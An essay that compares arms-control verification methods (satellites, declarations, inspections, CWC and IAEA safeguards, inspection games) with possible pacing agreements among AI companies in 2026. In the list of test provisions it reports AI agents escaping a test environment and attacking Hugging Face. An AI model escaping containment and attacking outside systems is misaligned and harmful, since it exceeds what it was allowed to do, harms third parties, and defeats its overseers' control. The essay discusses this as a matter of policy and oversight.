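# Arms-control verification applied to commitments between AI companies

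## What verification means and what AI companies might promise each other

Two rival AI companies may each be willing to slow down if the other does too. But neither can see inside the other to check, so both carry on at full speed. States had the same problem with nuclear and chemical weapons. They addressed it through verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, so that others don't have to take its word. Over several decades of treaties, they came to rely on three methods: watching each other from outside, declaring and exchanging data, and sending in inspectors.

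In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, pressed their employers to find a way to slow down together. That July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported the same week that some experts wanted a deal similar to nuclear arms control agreements, with mutual limits and a way to check them.

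The case above is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so proof that a rival has slowed down is simply an opportunity to get ahead. In an assurance game, each side prefers a joint slowdown even to racing ahead alone, and good evidence that the other is slowing down may be enough to keep both slow. It is hard to say which game the AI companies are in. Their leaders talk as if they lacked only assurance about their rivals. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock-market listings, although OpenAI said it would not list that year. The stronger the financial incentive to race, the more a commitment needs penalties for violations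 as well as evidence of compliance.

### Three ways of checking

The three types of verification method differ in how much consent they need from the party being checked. National technical means (NTM) need the least. A state uses its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods to check compliance with a treaty from outside the other state's territory. Under the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

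Cooperative transparency measures are steps that a party takes so that others can check it, such as declarations, notifications, data exchange and displays. The party supplies the information itself. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia gave each other data on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year.

On-site inspection requires the most consent, because inspectors independent of the party examine its premises, equipment or records. The INF treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of missiles, let American inspectors keep a permanent post outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

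These methods depend on one another. A declaration of 400 launchers gives little assurance unless a satellite or an inspector could find an undeclared one.

### Detecting, judging, responding

Enforcing a commitment requires judging evidence and responding to it, as well as collecting it. Suppose that company A has promised company B to keep its training runs under a ceiling, and B learns that one of A's data centres has drawn full power for five weeks. B then has to judge whether A has broken its promise, because the load could come from a forbidden run, a permitted run or a surge of customers. A will have an explanation, and somebody must decide whether it is good enough and who carries the burden of proof. If it is not good enough, B has to respond by resuming its own training, going public, or turning to a regulator or a court.

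Verification is useful only if it detects a violation early enough for others to respond. A breakout is a secret or sudden departure from an agreement that gains an advantage before others can respond. The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the point at which it is too late to respond. If a forbidden run needs 90 days to give company A a lead that company B cannot recover, and B notices on day 40, the window is 50 days. B has to argue its case with A and carry out any countermeasures in that time. Even an accurate check would be nearly useless here if it took 80 days to produce a reliable answer.

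The length of a real window depends on how close the competitors are. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and called a six-week delay "very substantial". On that estimate, a violation hidden for one quarter could erase a company's entire lead.

### What there would be to check

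Treaty inspectors count physical objects, but the promises AI companies might make concern computations and files. Describing these promises requires a few terms.

Compute means the chips used to train and operate AI models, and the hours they run. Training produces a model by using the chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

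Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. It happens on the same kinds of chip as training and often in the same buildings. The two also overlap in principle. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, much of the work is producing the attempts, which is inference.

A company can also use a model internally, meaning that its own staff and automated systems work with the model before, or without, a public release. Internal use matters more than it did a few years ago. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's model, Claude, writes over 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's systems. If a new model does much of the work of building the next one (a process called recursive self-improvement), its largest effect on the race may come before any customer or competitor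 has seen it.

### Six test provisions

The following six commitments make useful test provisions because each turns on a different fact.

1. A ceiling on the largest training run. A rival has to know how many arithmetic operations went into the biggest run, and that no bigger one took place somewhere else. Two sums lead to the number. Starting from the model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Starting from the hardware, one multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, by the fraction of that speed they achieve, and by the seconds they run. So 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, achieving 40 per cent of that for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A rival may be able to guess the number of chips. It cannot see the 40 per cent, or whether all the chips worked on one job.

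2. A ceiling on the share of compute spent on capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. A share needs a whole, so the rival must know all the compute that the company commands, rented chips included. It must then know the purpose of each workload, which is one job run on the chips. Purpose is the awkward part. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more exactly could go into either column of the accounts, and the chips do the same thing in both cases.

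3. A delay before a new model is used internally. Here the rival needs two dates: when the company finished the model, and when its staff or systems first put the model to work. Anthropic has a rule of this kind already, if Freedom Bunker, a secondary source, reports it correctly. A newly trained model that advances the frontier stays out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. A rival relying on such a rule would also want to know which models count as advancing the frontier and what passes for safety work.

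4. Safety testing before release. The release is public, which gives the rival one fixed point for nothing. It would still have to learn whether the testers examined the same model that customers received, which tests they ran, how long they had, and what the company did about bad results.

5. A pause in a named kind of training. The rival must establish an absence: no workload of that kind, at any site, for as long as the pause lasts. There are recent examples of companies pausing alone. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning training for a time in the summer of 2026, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model (the first and broadest stage of training) by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Competitors learned of such pauses from the companies themselves.

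6. Prompt reporting of incidents. The rival needs to know of events that the company has every reason to keep quiet, and when the company first learned of them. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Holland & Knight describe it as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. That incident had a victim outside the company. An incident that never leaves the company's own network may have no other witness.

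Safety testing is probably the easiest of these commitments to prove, because a company can prove it with one model and one set of records. To prove that it kept to the ceilings or the pause, a company must show that something did not happen on any chip it controls, and even perfect evidence about one data centre is not enough.

### What companies had promised by December 2026

Employees took the first joint step in July 2026, when 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace development across the whole frontier. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, and the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories included Amodei,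 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the commentator thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

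Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents, and that companies should therefore take longer to align and safeguard their models. He did not ask for a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside the company, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents.
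- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately and unilaterally. Amodei calls them the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step depends on other companies and on the law. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads the essay as a request for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits.

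Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined the call on the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon followed. Miller writes that they endorsed "variations", so their shared wish to slow down should not be mistaken for agreement on a text. The one concrete part of Altman's support was a pledge that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies' pledges but doubts that either gives evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied.

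On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a shared text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

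The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) points out. It names no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits on different terms. Of the six test provisions, the Accord comes closest to safety testing. None of its four layers contains a ceiling, a delay or a pause, and reports of problems go to the company's own directors rather than to its competitors. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

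### Parallel pledges and agreements

A pledge and an agreement can contain the same words, but only an agreement entitles one company to complain when another breaks it. When Anthropic and OpenAI each announce that they will admit evaluators, each decides for itself what its announcement means and is free to drop it. Under an agreement, company B would restrain itself on the condition that company A did too. The two would need a shared definition of "training run" or "new model", and B would need some say in whether A had complied. Holland & Knight describes this kind of arrangement when it defines pacing agreements as coordinated commitments among frontier laboratories to slow capability development until safety research catches up.

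The Accord falls between the two. All the companies signed one document, but each one's duties cover only its own operations, and the four layers give no signatory a right to read another's audit. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could act against a company that broke its public promises under the Accord. Even then, the agency would bring the case, not the competitor that had slowed down in good faith.

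As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between AI companies to limit or delay development appears to exist. This conclusion deserves some caution because it rests mostly on the absence of reports of one. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September, but joint work on safety does not commit them to limit or delay development. Amodei, who would have had good reason to announce such a commitment, described the steps Anthropic had taken by November as voluntary and unilateral. The companies could have a private agreement, though the antitrust risk gives them a strong reason to avoid one.

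Anthropic's decision to postpone its training run therefore doesn't oblige anyone else to do anything. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

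## What each method achieved in nuclear and chemical treaties

### Watching from outside

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that each side would verify by its own national technical means, without sending inspectors onto the other's territory. Soviet negotiators had refused inspections because they feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against incoming missiles. The interim agreement known as *SALT I* (1972) stopped both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based long-range missiles.

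Three clauses in Article XII of the ABM Treaty made this possible, and SALT I has the same three. Under these clauses, each party uses its national technical means within international law, does not interfere with the other's, and does not use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The ban on concealment did not oblige anyone to change current construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise ambiguous cases and volunteer information about them.

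Satellite photographs can't show what a building's owners intend to do with it, so the negotiators wrote rules about visible features. They were particularly worried about early-warning radars, because a large radar that detects incoming missiles might also guide interceptors towards them. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore required each side to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there would be of little use for defending the interior, and the other side could check its position and direction by satellite.

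In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Construction had begun several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Soviet government claimed that the station was for tracking objects in space, but in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced inward and that the station contradicted Article VI. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was dismantled, and the Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. A year later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance,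 Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

Satellites caught the violation, but years late, and the admission took another six years. The delay did little harm because radars of this kind are slow to build. American analysts did not expect this one to operate before 1987, so Washington had about four years to respond. It also helped that nobody could move the radar once it was found, and that Washington had something to withhold.

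### Making weapons easier to count

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. This mattered more and more in the 1970s, as both sides built missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, was a 1979 attempt to deal with the problem without inspectors. The United States never ratified it, but each side pledged to observe it as long as the other did.

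Under SALT II, once a party had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit on launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, whatever it actually held. The parties applied this rule to all the launchers in the Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. To keep launchers out of the count, a party had to build them to look different from the outside.

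For aircraft, the treaty required "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed whether a plane could do a bomber's job. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a new coat of paint would not have been enough. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to alter its 31 tanker aircraft of a bomber type so that they visibly could not serve as heavy bombers.

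A type rule for AI would treat every data centre capable of a forbidden training run as if it were carrying one out, so nobody would need to look inside. But honest companies would use up their allowance on capacity they needed to serve customers, which would give them a strong reason to ask for a more precise method.

The superpowers adopted more precise methods in START I, which they signed in 1991. One was the exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Telemetry helps the other side work out how many warheads a new missile can release. A party can keep the other side from getting it by encrypting the signal, jamming the receivers, sending the data in a narrow beam or storing it in a capsule that falls to the ground. START I banned all four practices but allowed 11 encrypted or encapsulated tests a year. It also required each party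 to hand over its flight-test data, which the other could compare with what its own sensors had picked up.

START I also used serial numbers as unique identifiers for missiles. Without them, a party could show inspectors the same missile at two bases, or replace a declared missile with another and send the original elsewhere. An inspector who found a missile whose number was not on the list had evidence of a violation. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a lifecycle system. The parties tracked each missile from the day it entered the accounts until they destroyed or converted it, exchanged data on all of them, and checked a selection.

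Declarations are useful even when the party making them is willing to lie. A rival would have to know about many Russian bases to disprove a national total of missiles, but if Russia declares the number at each base, as Baker points out, a visit to one base can expose the lie. Detailed declarations also have to agree with other paperwork. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited this discrepancy when it concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

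Some measures were kept for reasons that had little to do with verification. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, wrote that the treaty no longer needed telemetry to confirm compliance. The treaty still included telemetry because several senators associated it with the success of START I and insisted on it.

### Letting inspectors in

The superpowers had tried to agree on inspections long before START. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so somebody would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings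 from seismology.

The difference between seven and three inspections a year mattered little technically, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Seven visits would give them a 10 per cent chance of reaching the test site, and three visits about 4 per cent. Neither would be much of a deterrent without other evidence to guide the choice. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside.

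Better sensors eventually did much of what on-site inspections would have done. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Scientists from different countries had spent two decades developing and trying out the concepts behind the network before the treaty existed. The treaty has never entered into force, so its provisions for on-site inspection remain unused.

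The breakthrough on inspections came with the 1987 INF treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the declared sites to check the list. These baseline inspections gave both sides an agreed starting point, so inspectors afterwards only had to account for changes, which they did by watching missiles being destroyed and visiting bases at short notice.

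Missile factories were harder to verify, because the plant at Votkinsk went on making a permitted missile after the ban. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the American post there, which had 30 inspectors and lasted 13 years, and a similar Soviet post at a plant in Utah. The inspectors monitored the fence and never entered the factory. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile could leave only through designated gates, with advance notice, and there the inspectors measured or weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. This could keep the inside of the factory secret because the banned missile was too big to leave by any other route, whereas a trained AI model can leave a building through a cable.

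Even for missiles, gate monitoring did not last. New START dropped it, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the treaty collapsed. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, particularly by satellites and other national means, was adequate in this case. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties' failure to make full use of the treaty's commission before the dispute became public and positions hardened. That may expect too much of a commission, because quiet talks can clear up a misunderstanding but are less likely to help if one side has decided to keep the missile.

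The INF treaty, START I and New START set annual inspection quotas ranging from 10 to 28. New START allowed each side 18 a year. Under that treaty, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked the declaration by counting the objects on its front end, under soft covers that hid the warheads' design. This let the treaty limit the warheads actually on the missiles to 1,550 a side, whereas SALT II had to count by type.

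All of this depended on both governments continuing to cooperate. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia declined to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation in New START. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. American satellites could still observe Russian bases throughout, but they could not count the warheads on a missile. The two governments lost the treaty's most exact evidence when they trusted each other least, and a company relying on a rival's cooperation would face the same risk.

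### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections and has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The convention sorts chemicals into lists by the danger they pose, and states declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities. Most of these plants belong to ordinary companies. The OPCW visits a selection of them to check that they are not making weapons, giving two to five days' notice depending on what the plant makes. The state is responsible for giving inspectors access under its own law, with a warrant where its constitution requires one.

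Companies accepted this partly because of managed access. Under the convention's rules for its most intrusive inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withholds is unrelated to a violation.

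A chemical inspector loses little when a site turns off its computer screens, because most of the evidence is in the pipes and samples. An inspector checking a training run would lose nearly all the evidence, so managed access for AI would have to hide some of what is on the computers while leaving the rest readable. The chemical rules contain no model for doing this.

The convention also lets a state demand a challenge inspection at short notice at any site in another state, declared or not. The inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can negotiate over what inspectors see, and it has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the site. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need the approval of at least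 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council, so an accused state would need far fewer supporters on the council to block one.

States have had the right to request challenge inspections for nearly three decades, but none appears to have done so, despite serious accusations, including those against Syria. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states do not invoke the right when the violator has a great power as its patron. States may also hold back because an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand for an inspection in return. The unused right may still have discouraged some cheating, but there is no good way to tell. A company that could demand an inspection of a competitor would have most of the same reasons to hold back, and would have to do business in the same market afterwards.

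### Sites that nobody declared

The worst failure in the record involved places that inspectors had no authority to search. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts. Inspectors originally concentrated on declared facilities. Iraq accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The programme came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War in 1991, by which time Iraq was close to building a bomb.

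Baker collects experts' explanations for why the negotiators did not design the original system to find secret sites. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities. They also thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle of their own, that governments would never accept searches of undeclared places, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding such places anyway. Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence agencies, and the others became outdated over time.

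In response, the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol declares much more, including research and equipment manufacture that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the locations the state lists, generally with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces in other places to test for traces of uranium or plutonium, although the state may offer an alternative if it cannot let them in. Each state has to agree to the protocol separately, and many have not.

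By one count that Baker cites, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the treaty as non-nuclear states, but no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspections at declared facilities seem to have led Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria to build secret sites instead. The Additional Protocol was meant to prevent that too, but it has had few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with a protocol in operation, and inspectors following up suspicions there found uranium particles at three undeclared sites.

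The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn where to look. It can also take a long time to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a verification protocol without reaching agreement. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory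 around it often contains valuable processes unrelated to weapons. AI data centres also have mixed uses, though they are much easier to find.

### Studies that compare the treaties

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, reviewed three types of agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. Within each type, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had several. Baker acknowledges that this record is thin. Neither superpower is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, an arsenal far above the agreed limits, so nobody knows how well the systems would have detected one. His account also ends in 2023, before New START expired. "No known major failure" refers to detection, and a system can detect violations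 well until a party withdraws.

This gives him what he calls qualified optimism about AI treaties. He considers agreements between states on very large training runs, verified by mechanisms built into the chips. Governments would object to the loss of secrecy, the cost and the lack of legal authority, but he argues that two preparations could make each objection no more serious than one that a nuclear treaty has overcome. Engineers need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments need to set up an incomplete system early, with powers they can extend quickly when the political will arises.

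The history supports starting small. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all declared facilities, and began looking for undeclared ones only after it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. But the IAEA took more than 30 years to get that far, and it needed the frightening failure in Iraq to take the last step. Different treaties also overcame different objections, so their success does not show that one agreement could overcome all of them together.

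Researchers at Uppsala University tried a more quantitative approach in April 2026, when about 60 people worked for two days on its database of arms control agreements. One team, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- the depth of access that inspectors get;
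- how automatically an inspection starts, or how easily a party can delay or reject it;
- how many phases of the weapon's life the mechanisms cover;
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions on national technical means.

The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and depth of access, at 2.0 each, followed by automatic triggers and phase coverage at 1.5. It gave less weight to independence and national technical means because it regarded them as institutional architecture. An online tool lets users adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

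START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are many exceptions, such as the Open Skies treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory and scores above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does, and that treaties between two parties get stronger verification than treaties among many.

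These scores measure what a treaty provides for on paper, not whether anyone detected a violation or how quickly. New START gets the same score, 56.84, for the years when inspectors visited bases and the years when none did. A treaty that relies on satellites alone can't score well on most of the six variables, yet the Americans detected the Krasnoyarsk radar under such a treaty. The comparison between two-party and many-party treaties is also shaky, because the three highest scores all belong to treaties between the same two superpowers, and the next highest belongs to the Iran deal, which had several parties. The low weight on independence might also seem odd to AI companies, whose main worry could be an inspector who reports to a competitor.

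Two other teams studied who carries out inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in the same 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, they did so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, and international bodies carried out the rest. International bodies were also responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén's team, which counts 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms, found that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in two-party treaties.

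Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a practical explanation. Two states can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Five AI companies would form ten pairs, which is awkward but feasible, so the case for a neutral body would rest more on credibility and trade secrets than on the number of pairs. The figures deserve some caution because they count clauses rather than visits, and a long treaty such as START I can contribute many clauses written by the same negotiators. Nine of 13 is also a small sample, and it includes rights that nobody has used.

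Hatz (2025) reviewed the wider literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covering 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know why a measure that worked for missiles would fail for AI. Explaining that failure requires knowing what the measure depended on.

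### Countable objects, few sites and slow breakout

Arms control treaties mostly limited what the parties could count, which sometimes differed from what they feared. Warheads cause the destruction, but they are small and secret, so for decades the treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers instead, and dealt with warheads through agreed counting rules. The IAEA similarly tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because both are fairly rare and give off radiation.

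When objects can be counted, inspectors can also check a few and draw conclusions about the rest. If a state has removed material from 5 per cent of a large stock of containers, inspectors who measure 45 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered container (1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90). That is about the detection rate the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive material. But sampling is poor at finding a single large violation. If the state has emptied one container out of a thousand, the same 45 measurements have a 4.5 per cent chance of finding it. The IAEA therefore adds quick, rough checks of many containers, which will reveal an empty one. A limit on the size of AI training runs is also hard to verify by sampling, because a single hidden run is enough to break it. Rough checks will help only if a large run looks different from ordinary work.

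The number of places to watch also matters, and negotiators deliberately kept it small. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, later cut to one. Later treaties confined missiles to named locations and limited the number and size of certain buildings. A missile seen anywhere else was itself a violation, whatever its purpose. The IAEA monitors far more places, over 1,300 facilities, using cameras, seals and about 3,000 verification activities a year. These methods work only at places the IAEA knows about.

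Finally, cheating took a long time. Building a missile force or a large radar takes years, so a satellite photograph could be months old and still useful. The IAEA similarly estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a weapon, and inspects often enough to detect a diversion within that time, typically every one, three or twelve months. Critics say that modern enrichment plants have made these intervals too long, and the IAEA has added some unannounced visits. If the leading AI companies are as close together as Amodei says, an inspector who came every three months could arrive after another company had taken the lead.

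## What theory says about checking a rival

Inspectors rarely see everything, so the parties to an agreement need to work out how much detection is enough. Game theorists took up this problem in the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. Both sides act strategically, and the inspector looks for a scheme that makes compliance the other side's best choice.

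### When cheating stops paying

The simplest version needs only two numbers, both measured against what a party would get by complying. A party that cheats without detection gains G. A party that cheats and gets caught loses L. If the probability of detection is p, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average, while complying brings zero. Cheating therefore stops paying when

p > G / (G + L).

By the usual standard, inspections deter a party if it expects to gain less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses this standard.

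Suppose a company would gain 30 units by secretly exceeding a ceiling on training runs and would lose 20 if its rivals found out. A detection probability above 30/(30 + 20), or 60 per cent, deters it. If the penalty falls to 5, the threshold rises to 86 per cent, and with a penalty of 1 it is 97 per cent, so weak penalties deter only when detection is nearly certain. A penalty of 270 would lower the threshold to 10 per cent, which even a fairly poor inspector could achieve.

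The probability p has to cover everything that must happen before the penalty arrives. If inspectors find 80 per cent of violations in time, but the other companies act on only three-quarters of the findings, the effective probability is 60 per cent, which just meets the threshold in the first example. False alarms raise that threshold. If an honest company has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake, it expects to lose 2 even when it complies, and the threshold becomes 64 per cent.

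### When the only penalty is a renewed race

Companies would need contracts or legislation to impose fines on each other. Without either, the obvious penalty for cheating is that the other companies start racing again. L is then the value of the joint slowdown to the cheater minus the value of an open race to it.

Compared with complying, a company caught cheating could lose a lot if it believes the slowdown averts a serious danger. It could lose almost nothing if it joined reluctantly, under pressure from its staff or the government. It could even gain, because if rivals discover the violation after four months, the cheater may enter the renewed race four months ahead. Even certain detection cannot deter a company in that position, so rivals have to detect the violation before the head start is worth having.

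Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this penalty for two profit-maximising companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each chooses how fast to develop its AI, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under a pacing agreement, both advance exactly as fast as safety research. If either departs from this, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, unless the risk is very high, this threat can sustain pacing only if each company does better when both pace than when both race.

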